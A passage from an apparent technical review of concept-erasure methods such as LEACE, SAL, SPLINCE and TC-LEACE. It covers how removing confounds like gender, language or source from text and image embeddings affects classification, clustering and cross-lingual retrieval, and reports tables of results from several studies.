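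| Share | No removal | INLP, all labels | SAL, all labels | INLP, 5,000 labels | SAL, 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

With 5,000 labels, INLP removed almost all of the sentiment signal even when sentiment and group were not associated, while SAL lost at most one point. This failure is therefore due to INLP itself.

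However, SAL's stable accuracy does not show that the projection left sentiment intact. A share of 0.8 gives an association β of 0.6, and global guardedness then forces the two groups' sentiment scores apart. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and classify 76% of each group's tweets correctly before removal. The shift lowers accuracy to 61% for positive tweets from the first group and negative tweets from the second, and raises it to 87% for the rest. Average accuracy on a balanced test set would fall only from 76% to 74%.

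Shao and colleagues also measured the difference between the two groups in the fraction of positive tweets that the classifier recognised. At a share of 0.8, this gap was 0.40 before removal and 0.18 after SAL. INLP reduced it to 0.01, but random guessing would also produce a gap near zero.

Methods without INLP's weaknesses can also lose the construct in this setting. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) reports low sentiment accuracy at shares of 0.7 and 0.8 for both INLP and its own non-linear method. INLP did well at 0.7 in Shao and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the number of rounds differed. Ravfogel and colleagues found that running more rounds lowers accuracy but narrows the gap between the groups.

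In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used the tweets to test a method that also hides the confound from non-linear classifiers. The method transforms the embeddings in many small steps, so they could track sentiment accuracy as the group became harder to detect. Accuracy fell more steeply in more skewed samples. They attribute this to skewed samples giving biased estimates of how embedding and group depend on each other in the wider population.

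How much of the construct is lost depends on the embedding model as well as the sample. Akbari and colleagues removed gender, the confound, from embeddings of short biographies and measured the loss in accuracy at predicting profession, the construct. They used profession labels to guide the removal. With embeddings from a DeepSeek language model, they hid gender completely with only a mild loss of accuracy. With BERT embeddings of the same biographies, the loss was greater. Since the people and their professions were the same, at least part of BERT's loss came from how it encodes gender and profession rather than from the association itself.

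### Biographies and toxic comments

Holstege and colleagues compared SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE, which remove the same directions but project onto different subspaces. In one experiment, they built samples of 75,000 biographies, half of them of professors, and varied the share of men among professors and of women among non-professors from 50% to 90%. In another, the construct was whether an online comment was toxic, and the confound was its language (English, German or French). The embeddings came from BERT and multilingual E5 models fine-tuned on the construct. After each projection, they refitted a logistic regression and tested it on documents in which construct and confound were unrelated.

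As the association grew, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL in both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy for any combination of construct and confound). At an association of 90%, LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance between embedding and profession and SAL left 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design.

The advantage depended on the logistic regression's penalty on large weights. When Holstege and colleagues made the penalty very small, the three methods became indistinguishable, as their theorem on refitted linear models predicts.

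The way the embedding models were trained may also have made the removal look more destructive than it would be with an off-the-shelf model. A network that learns to recognise professors from a sample in which 90% of them are men can use gender as a shortcut, which makes the profession and gender directions more similar. On the complete set of biographies, with all 28 professions and their natural association with gender, the refitted classifiers were about 81.5% accurate with or without a projection.

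Refitting is not possible when the projection acts inside a language model whose later parts stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested this case with prompts such as "The plumber wanted that", which the model may continue with "he" or "she". They gave each profession a stereotype score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men, and a factual score for how male it is by definition. "Waiter" has a high factual score and "waitress" a low one. They aimed to remove the stereotype and keep the factual part. They fitted each projection on 219 professions and tested it on prompts from the remaining 101, chosen so that the two scores were uncorrelated. The table shows the factor by which one additional point on each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she".

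| Model | Scale | No removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

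All three methods reduced the stereotype effect to a factor slightly below 1, where 1 means no effect, so a stereotypically male profession made "he" a little less likely. Formality's effect also reversed in the speech example.

SPLINCE kept the most factual gender, but in both Llama 2 models it raised the effect well above its original level. When Holstege and colleagues applied it to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual factor rose from 15.7 to 78.2. This increase also follows from the algebra, because SPLINCE preserves the covariance in the skewed fitting sample rather than the effect of the construct itself. In the speech example, with a correlation of 0.6, one more unit of conservatism at the same formality raises the second coordinate by 1 in the raw embedding, 0.74 after an orthogonal projection, 1 after LEACE and 1.56 after SPLINCE. The three methods rank in the same order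 in all three Llama models.

### Faces and chest X-rays

The main tests of TC-LEACE use image embeddings. Instead of resampling their data, He et al. chose 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", so that the association between construct and confound ranged from 0 to 0.68. They also used the 19,237 chest X-rays, where chest tubes and collapsed lungs have an association of 0.77 because the tubes are a common treatment for collapsed lungs. The algebra behind TC-LEACE applies to any embedding, but the sizes of the effects may differ for text.

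Their within-stratum audit measures whether the embedding reveals the confound among items with the same construct label:

1. Fit the projection on one part of the data.
2. On another part, train classifiers to predict the confound from the projected embedding together with the construct label.
3. On new items, compute the classifier's AUROC separately within each stratum.
4. Average the results, weighting each stratum by its number of pairs with one item from each confound group.

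A result of 0.5 means that the classifier found no information about the confound beyond what the construct label provides. The classifiers should include a neural network. The individual strata also need checking, because an average can hide a stratum where the confound is easy to detect.

The table gives AUROCs on the X-rays for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. For the chest tube, lower is better.

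| Prediction | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The LEACE embeddings would have passed a conventional audit, even though the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the images used for fitting. On new images, the AUROC was 0.804, lower than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone achieves, so the embeddings seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. TC-LEACE would have looked worse than LEACE in the same audit, although the two leaked almost equally within strata.

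LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. Before erasure, the classifier separated treated collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube with an AUROC of about 0.95, and untreated ones with an AUROC of 0.89. After LEACE, these fell to about 0.61 and 0.81, so treated patients became harder to diagnose than untreated ones. The formula based on raw embeddings predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons across tube status, but the observed loss was 0.128 because LEACE's guarantee holds only partly on new images.

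On the face photographs, the formula explained 92 to 96% of the variation in this loss across the 85 pairs, depending on the embedding model. A regression on the strength of the association alone explained 41 to 53%. A researcher can therefore estimate the loss to a linear classifier before erasing anything, but needs to know more than the strength of the association.

TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the linear loss on the X-rays. On the faces, it recovered about two thirds of the loss across confound groups for the most strongly associated third of pairs, whose average association was 0.23. It made almost no difference for the middle third and was slightly worse than LEACE for the weakest third. The planned test of whether TC-LEACE reduced this loss across all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple testing. The evidence for its benefit so far is limited to strongly associated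 pairs and one medical dataset.

Neither method stopped neural networks from detecting the tube. The estimate for patients without a collapsed lung was especially weak because only 170 of their images showed a tube, and about 100 of those were available for fitting. When He and colleagues fitted the projection on the same images they released, a linear classifier still detected the tube within each diagnosis after LEACE, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530. After TC-LEACE, the AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.483. This confirms that LEACE leaves linear information within strata even without sampling error.

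The experiments on biographies, comments and tweets come closest to a text version of this study. They vary the association and use unrelated or balanced test sets, but they do not test TC-LEACE. The gap between groups in the share of positive tweets recognised partly substitutes for the within-stratum audit, because it compares tweets with the same sentiment. But it measures only whether the sentiment classifier performs differently across the groups, and the embedding may still reveal the group in other ways.

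### Which failures belong to INLP

Closed-form methods avoid three of INLP's failures. Mean projection and LEACE do not depend on the few documents nearest a boundary, so they can find the right direction when a margin-based classifier finds a tilted one. They remove only one direction for two groups, so they cannot degrade the embedding over repeated rounds. Closed-form methods also need fewer labels, as SAL's results with 5,000 tweets show.

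The clean-classifier check still exposes a problem with LEACE when construct and confound are associated. In the earlier collection, where most immigration texts were tweets, LEACE replaced the topic coordinate x₂ with x₂ − x₁/5, where x₁ is the source coordinate. A fixed classifier that reads only x₂ does not use the source coordinate before the projection, but it does afterwards. If topic and source were not associated, LEACE would subtract nothing from x₂ and the classifier would pass the check. The proof by Kumar and colleagues concerns methods that rely on a trained classifier, but this example shows that their check applies more widely.

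Another check measures how well erasure preserves attributes that the researcher wants to keep. *MANCE* (2026), which also tests erasure on CelebA, compares how well the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated are preserved. If only the correlated attributes are damaged, the method is removing information because it occurs together with the target. For a collection of tweets and bills, the equivalent would be to test policy areas that are common in one source and rare in the other separately from those spread evenly across both.

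### What a planted association leaves out

Resampling creates an association that the researcher knows is an artefact, so a test set without it is the right standard. But a natural association may be part of what the researcher wants to measure. If senators' ideology influences which subjects they discuss, deleting part of ideology would improve a method's score on a test set that balances subjects across ideologies.

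Random discarding also changes only the number of texts of each kind. In the tweet experiments, one group's positive tweets are of the same sort at a share of 0.5 as at 0.8. In a natural collection, tweets and bills may also differ in subject within a policy area, as in the earlier example of border security and visas. A projection that performs well on a planted association may remove this difference along with source, and the loss would not show up in the experiment.

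The designs also require labels for both construct and confound. A researcher who has both can balance the data used to fit the projection in the same way, by keeping equal numbers of tweets and bills within each policy area. This makes the sample smaller, but the part of the cross-covariance that comes from the construct is then zero, and the estimated direction contains only differences between tweets and bills within policy areas.

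Finally, most of these experiments score a trained classifier, so they reveal little about clustering and document search, which depend on distances.

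## Tests on document collections with known topics and sources

Researchers who pool documents from several sources usually want to cluster or search them, and both tasks depend on distances between embeddings. Fan and colleagues tested both tasks on four collections labeled by source or language and by topic or event. For each of ten embedding models, they fitted LEACE on the source or language labels, applied it to every text, and compared the clustering and search results with those from the raw embeddings. They used the topic and event labels only for scoring.

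### Clustering by policy area

The first collection comes from the Comparative Agendas Project, which gives political scientists a common list of policy areas for comparing government activity. The collection has about 1,300 summaries of congressional bills, 1,300 newspaper articles and 600 executive orders, each labeled with one of 21 policy areas, such as education. Fan and colleagues ran k-means with 21 clusters and measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster. The table shows purity before and after LEACE for five of the models. MiniLM and the two GIST models are English-only, and the other two are multilingual.

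| Model | Bills and news | Orders and news | Bills and orders | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.329 → 0.463 | 0.391 → 0.448 | 0.269 → 0.411 |
| GIST-small | 0.380 → 0.549 | 0.421 → 0.515 | 0.422 → 0.513 | 0.330 → 0.483 |
| GIST-base | 0.373 → 0.534 | 0.380 → 0.534 | 0.425 → 0.498 | 0.320 → 0.470 |
| E5-small | 0.260 → 0.414 | 0.289 → 0.290 | 0.319 → 0.422 | 0.237 → 0.356 |
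| E5-large | 0.224 → 0.373 | 0.273 → 0.283 | 0.327 → 0.366 | 0.211 → 0.297 |

Purity rose for all ten models on every combination of sources. The highest purity was 0.549, which means nearly half the texts were still in clusters where another policy area was the most common, so source was only one of the obstacles to grouping texts by policy area.

The smallest gains were on the combined executive orders and newspapers. E5-small hardly changed, and E5-large rose by only 0.010. Fan and colleagues suggest that the source signal may be less distinct in this pair. But the six English-only models gained between 0.07 and 0.19 on the same texts, so the small gains must partly reflect how the multilingual models embed them.

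The way the collection was sampled favours projection. When Kiepura and colleagues rebuilt it, they kept at most 64 texts per policy area from each source. Bills and newspapers nearly reach this limit, so policy area and source are almost unrelated in that pair. The estimated source direction should therefore contain little policy content. The executive orders are less balanced, and none concerns culture. If a researcher collects tweets and bills without balancing them this way, subject and source will usually be more strongly related.

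### Finding the same case in another source or language

The other three collections contain pairs of documents about the same event. The first has summaries of US Supreme Court cases from the legal database LexisNexis, the website Oyez and Wikipedia. The second has summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions in German, French and Italian. The third pairs English news articles with Spanish, German or Chinese ones. Fan and colleagues kept up to 1,024 pairs in each setting and left any other documents in the pool as distractors. They used each paired document as a query and measured recall@1, the share of queries for which the closest document in the pool was the query's counterpart.

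| Pair | E5-large | Nomic-v2 | GIST-large | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.600 → 0.765 | 0.014 → 0.090 | 0.003 → 0.023 |
| Swiss cases, German and French | 0.300 → 0.852 | 0.596 → 0.767 | 0.039 → 0.152 | 0.008 → 0.030 |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | 0.831 → 0.983 | 0.968 → 0.979 | 0.144 → 0.551 | 0.040 → 0.260 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.209 → 0.381 | 0.254 → 0.384 | 0.305 → 0.414 | 0.231 → 0.313 |
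| US cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | 0.636 → 0.791 | 0.770 → 0.820 | 0.787 → 0.834 | 0.651 → 0.693 |
| US cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | 0.489 → 0.792 | 0.658 → 0.819 | 0.760 → 0.826 | 0.623 → 0.747 |
| News, English and other languages | 0.436 → 0.592 | 0.637 → 0.651 | 0.332 → 0.428 | 0.150 → 0.277 |

E5-large improved the most, from 0.175 to 0.826 on German and Italian. It had evidently learned to represent the two versions of a decision similarly, but the offset between the languages kept the search from matching them. The English-only models also improved, but still found few translations between German and the other two languages. Removing the language offset can't create a shared representation of meaning that a model never learned. Nomic-v2 already found most translations, so it had less room to improve.

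Among the US cases, Fan and colleagues found that the summaries LEACE changed most were mostly short statements of a ruling, with few facts to identify the case. Longer summaries that described the facts and quoted the decision changed least.

These collections also suit the method because every Swiss pair contains the same decision in both languages. Content is therefore almost identical across the language groups, and the difference between their means reflects little besides language. The results show that projection works when construct and confound are unrelated, but not what happens when the two are associated.

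Fan and colleagues also fitted LEACE on the documents they then searched, which could inflate the results. Kiepura and colleagues avoided this by fitting each map on half of a collection and testing it on documents from the other half. E5-small's recall@1 still rose from 0.106 to 0.658 for Swiss cases in German and French, so the improvement carries over to new documents.

### When the gain is large

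Projection helped most when one direction dominated the embeddings. Fan and colleagues found that, across the paired collections, the share of variance along the first principal component correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in recall@1. In the German and French Swiss summaries, this component separated the two languages almost exactly, so projecting out language removed the largest source of distance between documents.

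Percentages exaggerate gains from a low base. MiniLM's score on German and Italian rose from 0.003 to 0.023, an improvement of more than 600%, but the model still finds only about one translation in forty.

Gains are small when the embeddings already work well for the task. Fan and colleagues tested this on 28 benchmarks for matching translated sentences, using E5-large-instruct, one of the strongest models on the public ranking. The score changed by less than 0.01 on more than half of the benchmarks and never fell by more than that. A few scores rose considerably, one from 0.811 to 0.943.

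### Many small sources and short queries

Fan and colleagues found that removing the source did not help match English news articles about the same event. The articles come from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of texts. The mean embedding of such an outlet mostly reflects what its few articles are about, so removing the differences between these means removes content. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar outlets into broader groups, such as local and national newspapers, before fitting.

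Search with short queries gave mixed results. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*, applied LEACE to three multilingual search models and tested them on two collections. CLEF uses 133 English queries to search 241,000 documents in French, German and Italian. In LAReQA, each question and its answers appear in 11 languages. The table gives mean average precision from 0 to 100, which is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. LANCER is the paper's own method.

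| Model | CLEF, raw | CLEF, LEACE | CLEF, LANCER | LAReQA, raw | LAReQA, LEACE | LAReQA, LANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | 20.2 | 18.9 | 21.6 | 25.5 | 33.4 | 39.3 |
| mContriever | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| LaBSE | 24.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 64.5 |

LEACE helped mDPR and mContriever considerably on LAReQA but made little difference on CLEF, where mDPR got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that erasure may work less well for matching a short query to a long document than for matching two documents. This can't be the whole explanation, because LAReQA also matches questions to answers.

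The make-up of the pools probably matters more. LAReQA's pool includes texts in the question's language, but ten of the eleven correct answers are in other languages, so a preference for the same language hurts retrieval. CLEF's pool has no English documents, so this preference can't affect English queries. LaBSE had less room to improve because its developers trained it on millions of translated sentence pairs. A linear classifier identified the language of LaBSE's embeddings with 81.6% accuracy, compared with about 98% for the other two models.

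During training, LANCER adds a penalty equal to the average absolute correlation between the embedding's coordinates and the language labels, while the model continues to learn to match English queries with English documents. The model can then reorganise its embeddings to keep the information needed for search, whereas a projection can only delete directions from finished embeddings. LANCER beat LEACE in all six comparisons, but it requires retraining the model and embedding every document again.

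### Other ways to remove language identity

*A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021) reports that mean average precision on LAReQA improved by almost 100% for models whose languages were poorly aligned. This fits the table, where the model trained on translations gained nothing from LEACE.

*LANGSAE EDITING* measures how strongly multilingual-E5-large prefers passages in the query's language. The test pools ten languages from Belebele, a set of parallel passages. Chinese queries returned an average of 17 irrelevant Chinese passages in the top 20 results. To reduce this preference, the method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It then switches off the features that are active in at least 99.9% of the texts in a language, which reduced the average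 to 5.3. A feature that is almost always active adds a similar vector to every text in that language, so switching it off probably resembles subtracting a language mean. Like residualising, the method needs a language label for every text it edits.

On Belebele, average ranking quality (nDCG@20, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.536 to 0.653. Deleting the leading principal components gave only 0.539. That deletion helped Chinese queries (0.340 to 0.418) but hurt Arabic ones (0.485 to 0.419). A single set of leading directions evidently did not capture language equally well for all ten languages.

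Translations also allow a better estimate of the language directions. Lin and colleagues took 1,500 sentences in 15 languages and averaged the 15 versions of each sentence. Subtracting this average from each version removes the content they share and leaves mostly the effect of language. They found the main directions of these differences and projected them out at several layers of a general language model, Llama 2 7B. The table shows scores for matching translations between English and over 200 languages, with 14 directions projected out.

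| How the directions were estimated | Score |
|---|---|
| No deletion | 25.4 |
| Random directions | 24.9 |
| Differences between language means | 40.9 |
| Differences within groups of unrelated sentences | 44.3 |
| Differences within groups of translations | 49.4 |

Estimating the directions from true translations instead of unrelated sentences raised the score by 5 points. Matching the content keeps it out of the estimated directions, just as balancing tweets and bills within each policy area does. On English benchmarks, performance peaked when the projection deleted around 14 directions, the number of independent differences between 15 languages, and fell when it deleted more. Deleting the directions also helped eight languages that Lin and colleagues had not used to estimate them.

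The deletion even improved the average score on the English benchmarks, from 46.8 to 54.6. This is probably because English texts share a large component along the language directions, and deleting it makes cosine similarity depend more on their differences. Better alignment between languages can't be the reason, because these benchmarks contain only English.

### Removing a confound without labels

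Fan and colleagues needed a label for every document they used to fit LEACE, and labels can be lost when people merge and republish collections. They therefore also tried deleting the first principal component of the Supreme Court summaries. This matched LEACE for the E5 models; with E5-small, recall@1 on LexisNexis and Wikipedia was 0.356, compared with 0.353 after LEACE. It did not help MiniLM, where recall@1 was 0.231, compared with 0.313 after LEACE.

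Kiepura and colleagues examined this difference with three methods that need no confound labels:

1. Delete the first principal component.
2. Sort the texts into clusters with k-means and give LEACE the cluster numbers as if they were source labels. The number of clusters, up to eight, is the one that separates the texts best by a standard measure called the silhouette score.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder and select the 32 features whose activity depends most strongly on these clusters. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes when the autoencoder reconstructs an embedding. Give LEACE each text's coordinates along the 32 decoder directions as numerical labels.

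The table shows results for E5-small on documents not used to fit the maps. Each cell gives the leakage, measured as the AUROC of a linear classifier for the confound, followed by recall@10 or, for the Agendas texts, purity. A good method has low leakage and high recall or purity.

| Collection | Raw | First component | k-means | Autoencoder | LEACE with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, 3 languages | 0.999 / 0.492 | 0.906 / 0.897 | 0.577 / 0.969 | 0.615 / 0.916 | 0.577 / 0.969 |
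| Swiss laws, 3 languages | 1.000 / 0.784 | 0.911 / 0.950 | 0.644 / 0.981 | 0.672 / 0.938 | 0.644 / 0.981 |
| News, 4 languages | 1.000 / 0.597 | 0.927 / 0.811 | 0.797 / 0.814 | 0.699 / 0.811 | 0.649 / 0.877 |
| US cases, 3 sources | 0.999 / 0.626 | 0.882 / 0.721 | 0.699 / 0.787 | 0.727 / 0.770 | 0.615 / 0.800 |
| Agendas, 3 sources | 1.000 / 0.242 | 0.892 / 0.318 | 0.879 / 0.320 | 0.713 / 0.263 | 0.658 / 0.352 |
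| Bills and tweets | 1.000 / – | 0.678 / – | 0.612 / – | 0.653 / – | 0.609 / – |

All three methods improved on the raw embeddings wherever Kiepura and colleagues could score usefulness. On the Swiss collections, k-means found the languages without labels, and LEACE then produced the same result as it did with the true labels. K-means also worked almost as well as true labels on the bills and tweets, but that collection has no topic labels, so we can't tell how much of the policy content remained.

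Leakage stays above 0.5 even with true labels, largely because the map is estimated from a finite sample. For the bills and tweets, with 384 dimensions and about 5,000 fitting documents, the sampling-error formula from He and colleagues gives a ceiling of 0.65. The observed leakage was 0.609.

### Two ways to miss the confound

Label-free removal can fail because it deletes too few dimensions. A single component cannot capture all the differences between three languages. On the Swiss cases, deleting a second component lowered leakage from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised recall@10 from 0.897 to 0.968, almost the level achieved with true labels. The first two components contained 99% of the space spanned by the language differences, so the method had found the right directions but had removed only one of them.

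Deleting more dimensions does not help much if the leading directions encode something other than the confound. Two models gave opposite results on the same texts of US cases from Oyez and LexisNexis. The first component contained 98% of the source direction in E5-small but 5% in MiniLM. K-means chose the correct number of clusters, two, in both models. With E5-small, the clusters matched the sources well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With MiniLM, the index was near zero, and the leakage was 0.34 higher than with true labels.

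A linear classifier detected the source in MiniLM's embeddings with an AUROC of 0.986 on the version of this collection with all three sources. But source accounts for little of the variation in those embeddings, so methods that rely on the largest differences miss it. Source also harms retrieval less in MiniLM, which had a recall@10 of 0.697 before any removal, compared with 0.626 for E5-small. Source labels are still useful, because LEACE with true labels raised MiniLM's recall@10 to 0.749.

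MiniLM is typical in this respect. When Kiepura and colleagues repeated the Oyez and LexisNexis test with ten models, k-means separated the documents by source only with the three E5 models. With the other seven, the clusters were unrelated to source, and the removal left leakage almost unchanged.

Kiepura and colleagues diagnosed these failures with the true labels, so a researcher without labels cannot easily tell them apart. Labelling a random sample would let the researcher run the same checks, measuring how much of the confound's estimated direction lies in the deleted components and testing whether the clusters agree with the labels.

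### Less leakage but worse topics

On the Agendas texts, the autoencoder method hid the source better than the other two label-free methods but produced worse clusters. Its leakage was 0.713 and its purity 0.263, compared with 0.879 and 0.320 for k-means. Averaged over ten models, the autoencoder lowered leakage by 0.257 and raised purity by only 0.003, while k-means lowered leakage by 0.109 and raised purity by 0.123.

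The autoencoder method deletes 32 of E5-small's 384 dimensions, and some of these evidently carry policy content. To check whether the autoencoder itself caused this loss, Kiepura and colleagues instead deleted enough principal components, about 20, to change the embeddings by the same amount. Leakage fell further, to 0.687, but purity was 0.215, below the raw embeddings' 0.242. This makes sense if the leading components carry topic as well as source. The average embeddings of 21 policy areas differ along at most 20 directions, and in a collection that covers all areas, many of these directions should be among those with the most variance.

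Broad removal did less harm on the Swiss cases. Recall@10 was 0.916 after the autoencoder method and 0.969 after LEACE with true labels. Finding the same decision in another language depends on case-specific details, which are spread over more directions than the broad policy areas are.

### Why deleting the feature itself does not work

A natural way to remove an autoencoder feature is to project out its decoder direction d. Kiepura and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the same 32 features. The table gives results for E5-small on the Swiss cases in three languages, with leakage measured with a linear classifier and with a neural network. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.

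| What the map deletes | Leakage, linear | Leakage, neural network | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 |
| The decoder directions d | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.894 |
| The directions Σd | 0.616 | 0.838 | 0.914 |
| LEACE, coordinates along d as labels | 0.616 | 0.838 | 0.914 |
| LEACE, feature activity as labels | 0.812 | 0.901 | 0.933 |
| LEACE, coordinates along 32 random features | 0.630 | 0.842 | 0.909 |
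| Leading principal components, same total change | 0.600 | 0.817 | 0.882 |
| LEACE, true language labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 |

Deleting the 32 decoder directions left the language almost perfectly detectable, with a leakage of 0.998. Deleting the same directions after multiplying them by the covariance matrix reduced it to 0.616. To see why, consider a text's coordinate along d, which is d · x. Projecting out d sets this coordinate to zero, but other parts of the embedding still covary with what the coordinate used to measure. The covariance between the whole embedding and the coordinate is

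Cov(x, d · x) = Σd

Σd is therefore the direction to delete to remove all linear information about the feature. Haufe and colleagues apply the same correction, multiplying by Σ, to classifier weights. LEACE makes this correction automatically, so it deletes the same directions as the projection in the third row and leaves the same linear leakage.

Multiplying by Σ also makes the choice of feature less important. If e₁, e₂, … are the principal components and λ₁, λ₂, … their variances, then

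Σd = λ₁(d · e₁)e₁ + λ₂(d · e₂)e₂ + …

The strongest components get the largest weights, so Σd points more towards them even when d does not. If language causes most of the variation, many different features will lead to nearly the same deletion. Consistent with this, 32 features chosen at random from the autoencoder's dictionary did almost as well as the selected ones. Choosing features with the true language labels improved leakage by at most 0.005.

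Kiepura and colleagues also compared the autoencoder method with removing principal components, matched to change the embeddings by the same amount, on five more combinations of collection and model. Average leakage was lower with principal components in every case, although the interval for the news articles reached zero. Usefulness was worse in three of the six settings, about equal in two and better in one. These results give little evidence that the autoencoder isolates the confound more precisely than deleting the directions of greatest variance does.

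The table also shows that leakage is a poor guide to search quality. Deleting the decoder directions hardly reduced leakage, yet it raised recall@10 from 0.492 to 0.894. Search improves once the offset between languages is small compared with the differences between cases, but a linear classifier can still use a small offset if the texts vary little along that direction.

### What a neural network still detects

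After LEACE with true labels, a neural network still identified the language of the Swiss cases with an AUROC of 0.923, although a linear classifier reached only 0.577. The network scored 0.958 on the Swiss laws and 0.880 on the US cases. Huang and colleagues also found that a neural network could recover the language from embeddings trained with LANCER. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment with 300-dimensional embeddings, LEACE lowered a classifier's accuracy on the erased attribute from 88.0% to 84.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

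This remaining confound information often does little harm to search and clustering. The Swiss cases with a non-linear leakage of 0.923 also had the best recall@10 in the table, 0.969. The leakage matters more if the researcher passes the embeddings to a neural network, which could use the confound, or has promised to hide an attribute for privacy.

Removing more dimensions makes the confound harder for the neural network to detect. Deleting about 22 principal components lowered its AUROC on the Swiss cases to 0.817, compared with 0.923 when LEACE deleted two dimensions, but it also lowered recall@10 from 0.969 to 0.882. Saillenfest and Lemberger found a milder trade-off with their method, LEOPARD. Keeping only 75 of 300 dimensions reduced accuracy on the erased attribute to 75.8% and accuracy on the main task from 75.8% to 73.8%.

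### Effects on unrelated tasks

Researchers often reuse embeddings, so an erasure map that helps with one collection should not make them worse for other tasks. Fan and colleagues tested this by applying two maps, unchanged, to 16 public benchmarks covering legal search, news search and sentence similarity. One map had been fitted on bills and newspapers, the other on LexisNexis and Wikipedia. Across two embedding models, no score fell by more than 0.009, and most barely changed. Fan and colleagues conclude that erasure does not otherwise degrade the embeddings.

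This finding covers only very narrow maps. Each map separated two sources and so deleted one dimension, out of 384 for MiniLM and 768 for the other model. Kiepura and colleagues transferred broader maps to the same five legal search tasks. The autoencoder method, which deletes 32 dimensions, lowered the average nDCG@10 by 0.007 to 0.020, depending on the model and the collection used for fitting. Deleting principal components with the same total change lowered it by 0.006 to 0.017, and the losses grew with the number of components. The effects on sentence similarity were small. MiniLM's average on these tasks was about 0.50 in the tests by Fan and colleagues, so a loss of 0.020 is roughly 4%. The two studies are consistent, since deleting one or two dimensions barely affects search scores and deleting dozens lowers them by a small but measurable amount.

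Neither study tests maps fitted on a collection where the construct and confound are associated, and Kiepura and colleagues list this among the questions they did not investigate. A benchmark on unrelated texts would probably not reveal the resulting loss, because the loss affects one construct, not the embeddings in general.

The two studies disagree about deleting the first principal component. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, deleting a component fitted on one collection ruined performance on others. MiniLM's score on a search task about corporate lobbying fell from 0.864 to between 0.012 and 0.016. Kiepura and colleagues also applied a projection fitted on one collection to others, using the same model and tasks, and found only small effects. Deleting one of 384 dimensions should not reduce a search model to near-random results, so the collapse probably comes from how Fan and colleagues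 implemented this baseline. It is therefore weak evidence against deleting principal components. A better-documented problem with the method is that the leading components may not contain the confound.

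## Applied studies that isolate attitudes, style or authorship

In applied studies, researchers can rarely check their results directly, because they remove the confound to measure something nobody has labelled, such as how a political debate changes. By contrast, someone who searches for the Italian version of a Swiss ruling can check whether the right ruling came up. Applied researchers rely instead on indirect evidence, such as party labels or human ratings of a sample. This evidence often shows that the cleaned embeddings still contain the construct, but it seldom shows whether the cleaning removed part of it.

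### Toxic language and the content of a debate

*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* measures how much a platform changes political discussion by deleting toxic posts. The researchers embedded 5 million American political tweets with BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, and took toxicity scores from Google's Perspective tool. A score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of readers who would call the tweet toxic. The measure of change is the Bhattacharyya distance between the embeddings before and after the deletion, which treats each set as a normal distribution:

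distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln(det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two mean embeddings, Σ₁ and Σ₂ the two covariance matrices, and Σ their average. The first term grows when the mean moves, and the second grows when the spread changes. Deleting the 3% of tweets that scored above 0.8 changed the distribution about as much as deleting four of the collection's 67 topics at random. Deleting the same number of tweets at random did not change it.

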